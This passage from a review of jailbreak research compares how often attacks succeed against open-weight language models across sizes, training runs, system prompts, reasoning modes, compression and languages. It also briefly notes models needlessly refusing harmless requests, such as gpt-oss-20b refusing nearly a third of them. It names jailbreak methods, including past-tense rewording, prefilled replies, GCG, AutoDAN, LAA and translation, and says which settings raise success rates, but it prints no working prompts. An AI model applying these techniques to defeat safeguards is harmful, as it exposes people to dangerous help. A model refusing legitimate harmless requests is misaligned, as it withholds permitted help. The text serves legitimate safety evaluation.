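Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from its Qwen base with the same 1,000 science and reasoning problems, plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety. They did the same with a Llama model. The table gives the attack success rates without and with the safety examples:

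| Test | Qwen-based, without | Llama-based, without | Qwen-based, with | Llama-based, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Attack adapted to the model | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Request reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Reply started for the model | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak, a set of varied jailbreaks | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

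The Qwen-based model kept its maths and science ability. It still produced excuses in about 37% of the cases where it ended up answering safely, but it no longer acted on them.

The safety examples helped against every attack, but jailbreaks still succeeded two to four times as often as plain requests. The full set of 1,000 safety examples gave a similar result on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach's examples contained only plain harmful requests, so they conclude that safety training also needs adversarial examples. Reflection's training for Beam included both kinds.

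If 50 examples can make a 75-point difference, when a developer does safety work may matter more than how much it does. A developer that trains refusals carefully but then adds reasoning training without any safety examples could release a model that answers most harmful requests, while one that does far less safety work could avoid the problem by adding a few safety examples at the right stage.

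### Testing different safety training on the same model

To find out how much safety training explains, researchers would need to give copies of the same pretrained model the safety training of different developers and keep the rest of the training the same. They would then repeat this with a second pretrained model. With invented attack success rates, the results might look like this:

| | Developer A's safety training | Developer B's safety training |
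|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model 1 | 20% | 70% |
| Pretrained model 2 | 25% | 75% |

Here, changing the safety training moves the rate by 50 points and changing the pretrained model moves it by 5, so safety training explains most of the difference. If the 70% and the 25% were swapped, the pretrained model would explain most of it.

Each combination would need several training runs, because random variation in training can also change a model's robustness. The researchers would need to test each model with single prompts, long conversations and adaptive attacks, and measure how often it refuses harmless requests. Without this last check, a developer's method could rank higher only because it makes models refuse more requests of every kind.

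The full experiment would require developers to share their safety data and reward systems, which they may not want to do. But a developer could run part of it alone by applying its own safety training to a competitor's published pretrained model and comparing the result with the competitor's finished model.

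## Model size, capability and chance in training

Two developers could use the same safety training and still release models that differ in robustness, because one model might be larger or more capable, or because training results might vary by chance from run to run. Size seems to matter a good deal against fixed jailbreak templates, but not consistently against other attacks. Capability alone explains little of the difference in robustness. Chance can account for small gaps between models, but probably not for the largest ones.

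### The same requests on small and large models

Many people choose a small model because their hardware can't run a large one, so it matters whether small models are also easier to attack. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models, ten of them open-weight. Each model received 400 harmful requests in plain form, then the same 400 inside published jailbreak templates. A classifier modelled on JailbreakBench's judge scored the replies. These are the attack success rates for the open-weight models, with a measure called the log-odds shift in the last column:

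| Model | Developer | Parameters | Plain requests | With templates | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Alibaba | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Meta | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
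| Llama-3.1-70B | Meta | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Google | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Microsoft | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 |

With 400 requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to five points. The drops within the Qwen2.5 family, from 70.8% to 12.6%, and within the Llama family are both far larger.

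### Measuring the effect of a template with log-odds

Which model looks more sensitive to templates depends on whether the change in success rate is measured as a difference or a ratio. Templates raised the rate by 59 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 11 points for Qwen2.5-72B, which makes the small model look much more sensitive. The large model looks more sensitive by ratio, because its rate became 7 times as high and the small model's 6 times as high.

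Both comparisons depend on where a model starts. A model that answers 11.8% of plain requests can't become more than about 8.5 times worse, because its rate can't exceed 100%. Pal therefore compared the odds of success, which have no upper limit. If p is the success rate, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), or the number of successes for each failure. The log-odds shift is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds:

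shift = ln(odds with templates) − ln(odds with plain requests)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the calculation is:

- Plain requests: 0.088 ÷ 0.912 = 0.096, and ln(0.096) ≈ −2.34
- With templates: 0.512 ÷ 0.488 = 1.049, and ln(1.049) ≈ 0.05
- Shift: 0.05 − (−2.34) = 2.39

A shift of 2.39 means templates multiplied the odds of success by e^2.39, or about 11. For all twelve models, the shift was between 1.7 and 2.9, which multiplies the odds by roughly 6 to 18.

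On this scale, templates affected small and large models to a similar degree. The average shift was 2.33 for the six smallest models and 2.00 for the other six, and this difference may come from errors by the judge. Large models complied with so few plain requests (about 7 of 400 for Qwen2.5-72B) that a few false positives would distort their baseline rate. If the judge caught 90% of true successes and wrongly flagged 1% of failures, the corrected averages would be 2.59 for the smaller models and 2.56 for the larger ones.

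The large models' advantage therefore comes mostly from refusing more plain requests. The models also ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as on templates. This similarity won't hold for every attack, since Microsoft's Phi-4 resisted fixed prompts well in other tests but usually failed against adaptive attacks.

### Whether size caused the difference

Pal's small and large models differed in more than size. Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters on a single rented graphics chip, with their weights compressed to four bits each, and accessed the larger ones through hosting services. Compression can weaken refusals, and a host may add filters. The temperature settings also differed. Pal notes that running the same model both ways would be the decisive check, but didn't do it.

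Another part of the study allows a rough comparison between hosted and local copies of the same model. To test whether a request's apparent location matters, Pal sent template attacks to a hosted copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The attacks succeeded about 48% of the time on average, compared with 51.2% for the compressed local copy. The hosted test used only one of the two template collections, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but hosting alone seems unlikely to explain most of the 39-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B.

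The judge is a more serious problem because it was least reliable on the models that looked weakest. One person rechecked about 80 replies per model, and Pal measured agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa fell from 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and its correlation with attack success across the twelve models was −0.96.

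Many of the small models' replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. To see how much these could matter, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every one of them as a success and subtracted them all:

| Model | Unclear replies | Success rate before subtracting them | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.1% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
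| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.4% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.7% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.4% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.1% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

The gap between the large models and the rest remains under this harsh test, but the steady fall with size disappears because the two smaller Qwen models have almost the same results. The study is therefore good evidence that the 70-billion-parameter models resisted these templates better than the smaller models in the same families, but weak evidence about differences among the small models.

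Release date and safety training may also affect robustness. The two small Llama models come from a later release than the 70-billion-parameter model, and a developer may put more safety work into its flagship than into a model meant for phones.

### Two models that don't fit the trend

Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini failed less than half as often as Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, which are only slightly smaller. Phi and Gemma differed by about 40 points, as much as Alibaba's 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models did. A buyer with limited hardware could gain as much robustness by switching to another developer's model as by moving to a model ten times the size.

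Pal describes Phi-3.5-mini's lead as the study's least stable result, because the model ties with Llama-3.1-70B once unclear replies are subtracted. That seems too cautious about the comparison with small models, because Phi-3.5-mini's rate after the subtraction is 16.2%, still less than half of Llama-3.2-3B's 36.4% and Gemma-2-2B's 43.6%. A better reason for caution is that Phi-3.5-mini was the only local model known to run without random sampling, which may have helped it.

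Pal also compared the internal activations of Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B when they refused and when they complied. The distance between the two groups of activations, measured relative to their spread, fell from 6.8 to 4.0 in Phi when Pal added templates. In Qwen it fell from 1.6 to 0.4, which left the two groups almost indistinguishable. Phi's greater separation could explain why it held up better, but Phi is more than seven times the size of the Qwen model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

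Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, by contrast, has 47 billion parameters but failed more than twice as often as Llama-3.1-70B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (about 13 billion) for each token, and its result is less surprising if only those are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design and was among the most robust models in the study, so the design probably doesn't explain Mixtral's result. Mixtral was also the oldest model tested.

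### Why other studies found no benefit from size

By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that robustness did not correlate with size within a model family. They ran four attack methods on six families, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, so they concluded that training data and methods mattered far more than size.

An attack counted as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result didn't work, such as malicious code with a bug in it. This keeps a small model from looking safe just because it is incompetent. The exception was copyright, where the model had to reproduce the protected text. Those attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because smaller ones couldn't recall the text.

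Pal suggests several reasons for the disagreement, including the newer study's smaller models and its use of fixed templates rather than attacks optimised against each model. The smaller models can't be the whole explanation, because the steep fall from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B lies almost entirely within the range of sizes that Mazeika and colleagues tested. The type of attack is a more likely explanation. Pal cites a study of DeepSeek's distilled models in which the success rate of GCG, the attack that searches for strings of gibberish, rose with model size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

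Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks, which on average succeeded about 62% of the time against both DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B, and slightly less often against Qwen2.5-7B. In Pal's study, by contrast, templates succeeded 12% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 51% against Qwen2.5-7B. A large model that resists stock templates may therefore have no advantage over smaller ones against a more varied set of attacks.

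aiXamine's results seem at first to offer a simple rule. Deniz and colleagues report that scores rise with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then level off. Qwen3.5, for instance, climbs from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then gains only about 3 more points by 27 billion. But those are overall scores, which average nine areas including factual accuracy, privacy and secure coding. The jailbreak scores alone, where higher is better, follow no common pattern:

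| Family | Developer | Jailbreak scores from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 54.5 (0.8B), 62.8 (2B), 98.6 (4B), 99.5 (27B) |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 45.6 (E2B), 52.9 (E4B), 72.7 (26B), 73.6 (31B) |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 87.7 (20B), 91.9 (120B) |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 53.5 (1B), 49.2 (4B), 49.7 (12B), 48.0 (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | Meta | 67.6 (1B), 58.3 (3B), 55.4 (8B), 47.8 (70B) |

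Only Qwen3.5 changes sharply near 4 billion parameters, and the limit on reply length may have inflated its scores at that size and above. Gemma 3 barely changes with size, while Gemma 4 improves by 28 points. Both families come from the same developer, so size can't have the same effect regardless of training.

Llama-3.2-1B was the most robust Llama model in aiXamine, but it failed more often than the larger Llama models in Pal's test. Differences between the attacks may explain this too. A model that can't read aiXamine's ciphers can't answer the requests written in them, whereas Pal's templates use ordinary language, which even a very small model can follow.

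A smaller study is also inconclusive. Niloy and Rahaman found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, so larger models tended to be more robust. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

A fair comparison between developers should use models of similar size, or several sizes from each. It's hard to say whether its small size helped or hurt Google's Gemma-3-1B in Cisco's 2025 test, because larger models resist some attacks better and others worse.

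### Whether more capable models resist better

Size and capability are different, since a new small model can outperform an old large one. A more capable model can understand an unusual language or code that a weaker filter can't read, which gives attackers another way to jailbreak it. But the model might also recognise that someone is trying to manipulate it. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, recalled that some people once expected this to make jailbreaks much harder.

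Davies compared capability with robustness using data from the first Gray Swan competition, measuring capability by scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the result as R² = 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models were slightly more robust, but a model's GPQA score is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack.

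The second Gray Swan competition produced almost the same figure. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success (r² = 0.096). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong protective effect, no effect or a slightly harmful one. Both competitions mainly tested closed models working as agents, so they provide only indirect evidence about jailbreaks of open-weight models.

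Size and capability are only loosely linked to robustness in comparisons of individual models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a similar contrast between OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. GPT-4.5, which the study describes as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, wasn't correspondingly more robust.

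Capability and robustness sometimes rise together within one developer's range. Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, Opus, the most capable, was the hardest to hijack, and Haiku, the least capable, was the easiest. The developer may give all its models similar safety training, from which a more capable model may learn more. The developer may also do the most safety work on its best model.

### The case for targeted investment

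Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to deliberate effort by developers. The evidence comes from how long UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests:

| Comparison | Less robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
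| The same model, for other harmful requests and for biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The last comparison is the most persuasive. A model is equally capable whichever request it receives, so capability cannot explain a thirtyfold difference within one model. Companies have concentrated their defences on biological misuse, but some of the difference may arise because biological misuse is easier to defend against. UK AISI points out that a developer can block a topic more freely when few people have harmless reasons to ask about it.

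The pattern is milder in Pal's study, where templates got Qwen2.5-7B to comply with 53% of cybercrime requests but only 25% of those about chemical, biological and similar weapons.

Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. Testers improve with practice, so the same number of hours amounts to a stronger attack later on, and luck affects how soon someone finds a method that works. Neither problem could easily make a real difference of a few minutes look like one of several hours.

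The claim about investment is harder to check. UK AISI works directly with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix weaknesses, so it is well placed to see how much effort they make. But it hasn't published a measure of that effort to compare with the attack times, as it did for capability. Companies that invest heavily in safeguards may also differ in other ways.

Capability is also an unlikely explanation for the large gap in robustness that FAR.AI found more recently among four closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. All four were among the most capable models of their time, but the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated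 $14,000, but it broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for much less.

Much of this investment went into filters and quick fixes for newly found jailbreaks, which don't benefit people who download a model. UK AISI saw much less progress in open-weight models. For these models, only the developer's investment in training matters.

### Training the same model twice

A developer could train a model twice with the same data and methods and get different weaknesses. This is because training involves random choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training text. A number called a seed determines these choices.

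Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran Cisco's tests, measured the effect of chance in training in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 25 data recipes, each a way of choosing and filtering pretraining text. Each recipe had three pretrained one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed. The team gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models (25 × 3 × 2).

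Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, the team calculated how often the model didn't refuse, then measured how closely these rates matched between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models were weak on exactly the same prompts. These averages include a correction for the randomness of sampling only 20 replies:

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
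|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data recipe and safety training | 0.984 |
| Data recipe and safety training | 0.811 |
| Safety training only | 0.779 |

Two copies of one pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Changing the pretraining seed considerably lowered the correlation between models' failures, and changing the data recipe lowered it only slightly further. The correlations for these three comparisons ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

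Retraining a model with the same seed doesn't reproduce the same weaknesses. The team repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the text were identical, but tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out calculations made the runs diverge. Models from these repeats had a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds of that recipe. A developer that lost a model's weights probably couldn't recreate the model's particular weaknesses by repeating the training.

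### How much chance affects the overall rate

Two models can fail equally often while failing on different prompts, so the team also asked what determines the overall rate. They divided the variation between the 150 models into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Order of post-training examples | 19% | 11% to 37% |

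The choice of data therefore affects how often a model fails much more than which prompts it fails on. About half of the variation came from chance in the two stages of training, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether data or chance matters more.

These shares don't carry over directly to a comparison of developers. All 150 models had the same safety training, whereas developers' methods differ greatly. In Yong and Bach's experiment, adding 50 safety examples changed the attack success rate by about 75 points, far more than any effect of chance in this study.

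Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that random variation typically puts a single model's failure rate 3.44 percentage points from the average for its recipe. If two developers used identical methods and each released one model, the difference between the models' failure rates would have a standard error of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±9.5 points. This margin doesn't shrink when the tester adds more prompts, unlike the margin that comes from using a limited number of prompts.

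In Cisco's multi-turn test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air were 8.7 points apart. By this measure, chance in training could produce a gap of that size even if both companies had trained their models the same way, but it would be very unlikely to produce the 25-point gap between Phi-4 and DeepSeek v3.1.

The yardstick is rough because it comes from models with one billion parameters. The drop in correlation with a new pretraining seed also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment on models as large as those companies usually deploy. A single pretraining run at 7 billion parameters can take about 15,000 hours on a high-end chip, and the experiment needs several such runs for each recipe. Larger models with more safety training might vary either less or more.

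The judge also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered that to 27.8%, so the margin in true failures could differ. The main finding doesn't seem to depend on the judge, because human labels for four of the models also showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs. Replacing the safety data with another public collection also barely changed the result.

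### Attacks found on one model

The attack that works best on one model may not work best on another. The researchers compared 91 jailbreak templates across pairs of models. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same data recipe. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, it did worse on a model from a different run a quarter of the time.

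Reusing a jailbreak template chosen for one developer's model can bias a comparison between developers. Suppose a tester spends a week finding the best template for Developer A's model, then uses it on Developer B's. Developer B's model will probably look more robust than it is, because the tester never looked for its weakest point. Choosing the best of several jailbreaks separately for each model, as CAISI does, avoids much of this problem.

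A large collection of prompts transfers to other models better than a single template does. The team took the most successful 10% of prompts for each model and tried them on models from other runs of the same recipe. The prompts' success rate fell by only about 7% in relative terms. A large enough set of attacks found on one model can therefore give a reasonable estimate of another's overall weakness.

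Each run's pattern of weaknesses is distinctive enough to identify the run. Using a random set of 50 prompts, the team matched a model to the other model from the same pretraining run 98% of the time, out of 75 possible runs. A similar test might eventually show whether a company built its release on another developer's pretrained model. So far the method has worked only when both models had the same safety training in a different order, and a company adapting someone else's model would usually change much more.

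Chance in training matters less when choosing between two finished models than when comparing developers' methods or predicting how a developer's next model will perform. Every downloaded copy of a model has the same weights, so a real difference in robustness matters to the user whether it came from skill or luck. One good result could be luck, but luck is much less likely to explain a developer's good results across several model sizes and generations.

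## How settings, language and access to weights change the comparison

Identical copies of a model can differ in robustness because the people who run them choose different settings. A published attack success rate describes one model in one configuration, under one test. For example, in Cisco's eight-model comparison, attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b succeeded 6% of the time with single prompts and 40% in conversation. When Cisco tested the model again in 2026, the rates were 14% and 80%.

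gpt-oss-20b came second of eight in the earlier comparison, but its new conversation rate would have put it level with DeepSeek v3.1. Cisco doesn't comment on the change. The published weights were the same, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the attacker, the judge or the settings.

### The gpt-oss safeguard models

The 2026 test covered two sizes each of gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, a variant that OpenAI trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

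| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Cisco describes the safeguard variants' results as mixed across individual techniques, but in both tests their overall rates were worse than those of the standard model of the same size. The multi-turn rates are consistent with 98 conversations per model, and in a sample of that size, the gaps of 17 and 12 points are larger than chance would usually produce.

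The name "safeguard" could easily mislead a buyer. OpenAI meant these models to label text or filter another model's inputs and outputs, and recommends the standard versions for chat. Cisco tested them in chat because anyone who downloads them can use them that way. The results don't measure how well the models work as filters.

### Who runs the model

CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models itself. It warns that tests through the developers' own services or other hosts may give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Its figures are therefore suited to companies that run the models themselves, while a company that uses a hosted service needs a test of that service.

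Renters could get DeepSeek-V3/R1 from 23 of the 29 hosts that Li, He and colleagues (2026) observed in late 2025 for *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*. They note that hosts can differ in their safety filters, compression and limits on text length, but they measured factors such as price and speed, not safety. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve compressed versions without saying so.

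A host could also add a hidden system prompt that makes jailbreaks easier, perhaps by mistake. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes catching such changes by comparing a service's replies with those of a trusted copy. In *Ventor-QTest* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues instead send a service the same request many times and examine how the answers vary. These audits can show that a host has changed something, but not whether the change made the model easier to jailbreak.

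### System prompts

Most companies give a model a system prompt describing its job, but jailbreak tests usually leave the model in its default state. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how this difference affects seven open-weight models, all from 2023 or 2024.

They prepared attacks on 50 AdvBench requests against each model in its default state. They then sent the same attacks again under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. The temperature was zero throughout, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The three attacks were PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts that people have written) and LAA (which tunes a prompt using the probabilities the model gives to its next words). These are the results for LAA:

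| Model | Default ASR | Lowest ASR with a personality prompt | Highest ASR with a personality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts gave a higher rate than the default. Chance alone would produce about 17 or 18 such combinations, because a default no different from the other prompts would have the highest of the six rates only one time in six. The size of the largest changes, such as the rise from 2% to 58%, is better evidence of an effect.

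Attack success rates changed more than the ranking of developers did. Under LAA, all four of Meta's Llama models had lower rates than Qwen, Vicuna and Mistral in all six states. The ranking among Meta's own models did change. Llama-2-7B was more robust than Llama-2-13B by default, but under the conscientiousness prompt LAA succeeded 58% of the time against Llama-2-7B and 14% against Llama-2-13B.

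By default, AutoDAN succeeded 54% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 8% of the time against Mistral-7B. Under the agreeableness prompt, the order reversed, with success rates of 2% against Llama-3.1-8B and 18% against Mistral-7B.

Park and colleagues also tried LAA on the two Llama 2 models with 15 role prompts that users had shared online, which are closer to what a business might write. The smaller model was more vulnerable than the larger one under 13 of the 15 prompts, the opposite of the default result. With a "Data Analyst" prompt, for example, the attack success rate was 74% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger.

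Some of these effects depend on which requests are tested. On two other request sets, which the team scored by keywords, LAA failed against Llama-2-7B in every state, but Llama-3.1-8B's improvement under the extraversion prompt appeared on both sets. Undisguised requests also failed in every state, so the personality prompts changed how well the models resisted attacks but not whether they refused undisguised requests.

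### Temperature and reasoning mode

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature zero, the label changed between tries for about 5% of requests to both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. At temperature 1.0, it changed for 13% of requests to Gemma and 24% to Llama.

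Higher temperatures didn't raise the average compliance rate, which was lowest at 1.0, perhaps because some replies became less coherent. Temperature therefore matters most when an attacker can try again. It can also change how well a particular jailbreak works. In Park and colleagues' tests, LAA's success rate against Llama-2-7B in its default state rose from 2% at temperature zero to 20% at 1.0.

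Many newer models also let the user switch reasoning on or off. Two studies compared these modes in Alibaba's Qwen3, using the same weights for both. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used harmful requests without added attacks. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) used four jailbreaks, including GCG, which searches for strings of gibberish.

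| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | GCG success, reasoning off | GCG success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 18.5% | 25.5% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 26.0% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of attack, request set and model size that Yang tested on Qwen3. The figures from Latif and colleagues count only the final answer, but users of an open-weight model can usually read the reasoning too, and it may contain harmful help even when the final answer is a refusal.

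Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. It made xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast much harder to attack in conversation. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded slightly less often on average against reasoning models than against others (42.5% versus 45.5%), but an automated multi-step attack succeeded about twice as often against the reasoning models. A deployer who turns reasoning off to save time or money can't tell from the published score whether the model will become more or less robust.

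### Compression

Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and it was one of the uncontrolled differences in Pal's study of model size. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, isolated its effect by sending Qwen3-4B the same 300 harmful requests at several levels of compression:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
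| Uncompressed (16 bits per weight) | 14.7% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% |
| 4-bit, AWQ method | 11.0% |
| 4-bit, simpler method | 19.0% |

With 300 requests, chance could explain the differences from the uncompressed model. The eight-point gap between the two 4-bit versions is harder to attribute to chance, so a buyer can't know what to expect from the label "4-bit" alone. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the simpler 4-bit method raised the rate from 57% to 78%, but it also made 42% of the replies incoherent, and incoherent replies may not help anyone.

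Agnihotri and colleagues then searched for text that would jailbreak the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B but not the original. On new requests, the text they found widened the gap between the two versions from 8 points to 14, mostly because the original refused more often. The effect is modest, but a test of the uncompressed model could miss an attack of this kind.

### Robustness outside English

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. Four of the models have open weights, two from Alibaba and two from Meta. The team sent each model 200 HarmBench requests undisguised, and again with two jailbreaks. One was a prompt from the LAA method, tuned on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other rewrote the request as a logical formula. The "other" columns average the nine languages besides English:

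| Model | Plain, English | Plain, other | LAA prompt, English | LAA prompt, other | Logic, English | Logic, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 24.0% | 99.0% | 85.6% | 80.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 14.4% | 99.5% | 90.3% | 59.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 32.7% | 94.5% | 84.4% | 74.0% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | 24.1% | 47.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% | 51.9% |

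On plain requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop in safety outside English. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in English, but in Turkish it gave unsafe answers to 46.5% of requests, compared with 26.5% for Qwen. The other three models had similar drops, so the results don't show a consistent difference between the two developers.

Jailbreaks mostly worked less well outside English, probably because complicated prompts work only on models that can follow them. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, against which the LAA prompt succeeded 23.5% of the time in Spanish and German but 92% of the time in Turkish.

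These rates leave out replies that the judge found invalid, which may make models look more robust than they are in languages they write badly. Native speakers checked samples of the judge's labels in every language except Swahili. These checks matter because Nguyen and colleagues found that scores for attacks in less common languages depended almost entirely on the judge.

Defences were just as uneven across models. When Atil and colleagues asked each model to check its own answer for harm, the rate of unsafe answers to plain English requests roughly halved for Llama-3.1-70B but more than doubled for Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained small filters on Qwen2.5-7B's replies. When tested on other models' replies to plain requests, one filter caught 89% of the unsafe replies, but 45% of the replies it flagged were safe. A filter trained on one developer's model may need retraining for another's.

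Newer models show a wider split. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 HarmBench requests into templates with the harmful details left blank, translated the templates into up to 60 languages and then filled in the blanks in each language. They also made harmless versions to measure needless refusals.

| Model | Developer | ASR, original English | ASR, translated | Harmless requests refused |
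|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Allen Institute for AI | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Language changed the models' ranking here as well as their level of robustness. Olmo tied for first in English but came last when the requests were translated. Llama showed the opposite pattern to Meta's older 70-billion-parameter model in the ten-language study. On a second set of 500 requests, Olmo and Apertus again lost the most robustness, while Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss stayed below 1%.

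Qwen3.5 also withstood almost every attempt when the team wrapped the requests in jailbreaks, so its robustness extends beyond aiXamine, where its scores were near-perfect. A model related to gpt-oss judged the replies and Gemma 4 wrote the translations, which could have favoured gpt-oss and Gemma 4. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the refusal figures are probably too high.

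### When the attacker has the weights

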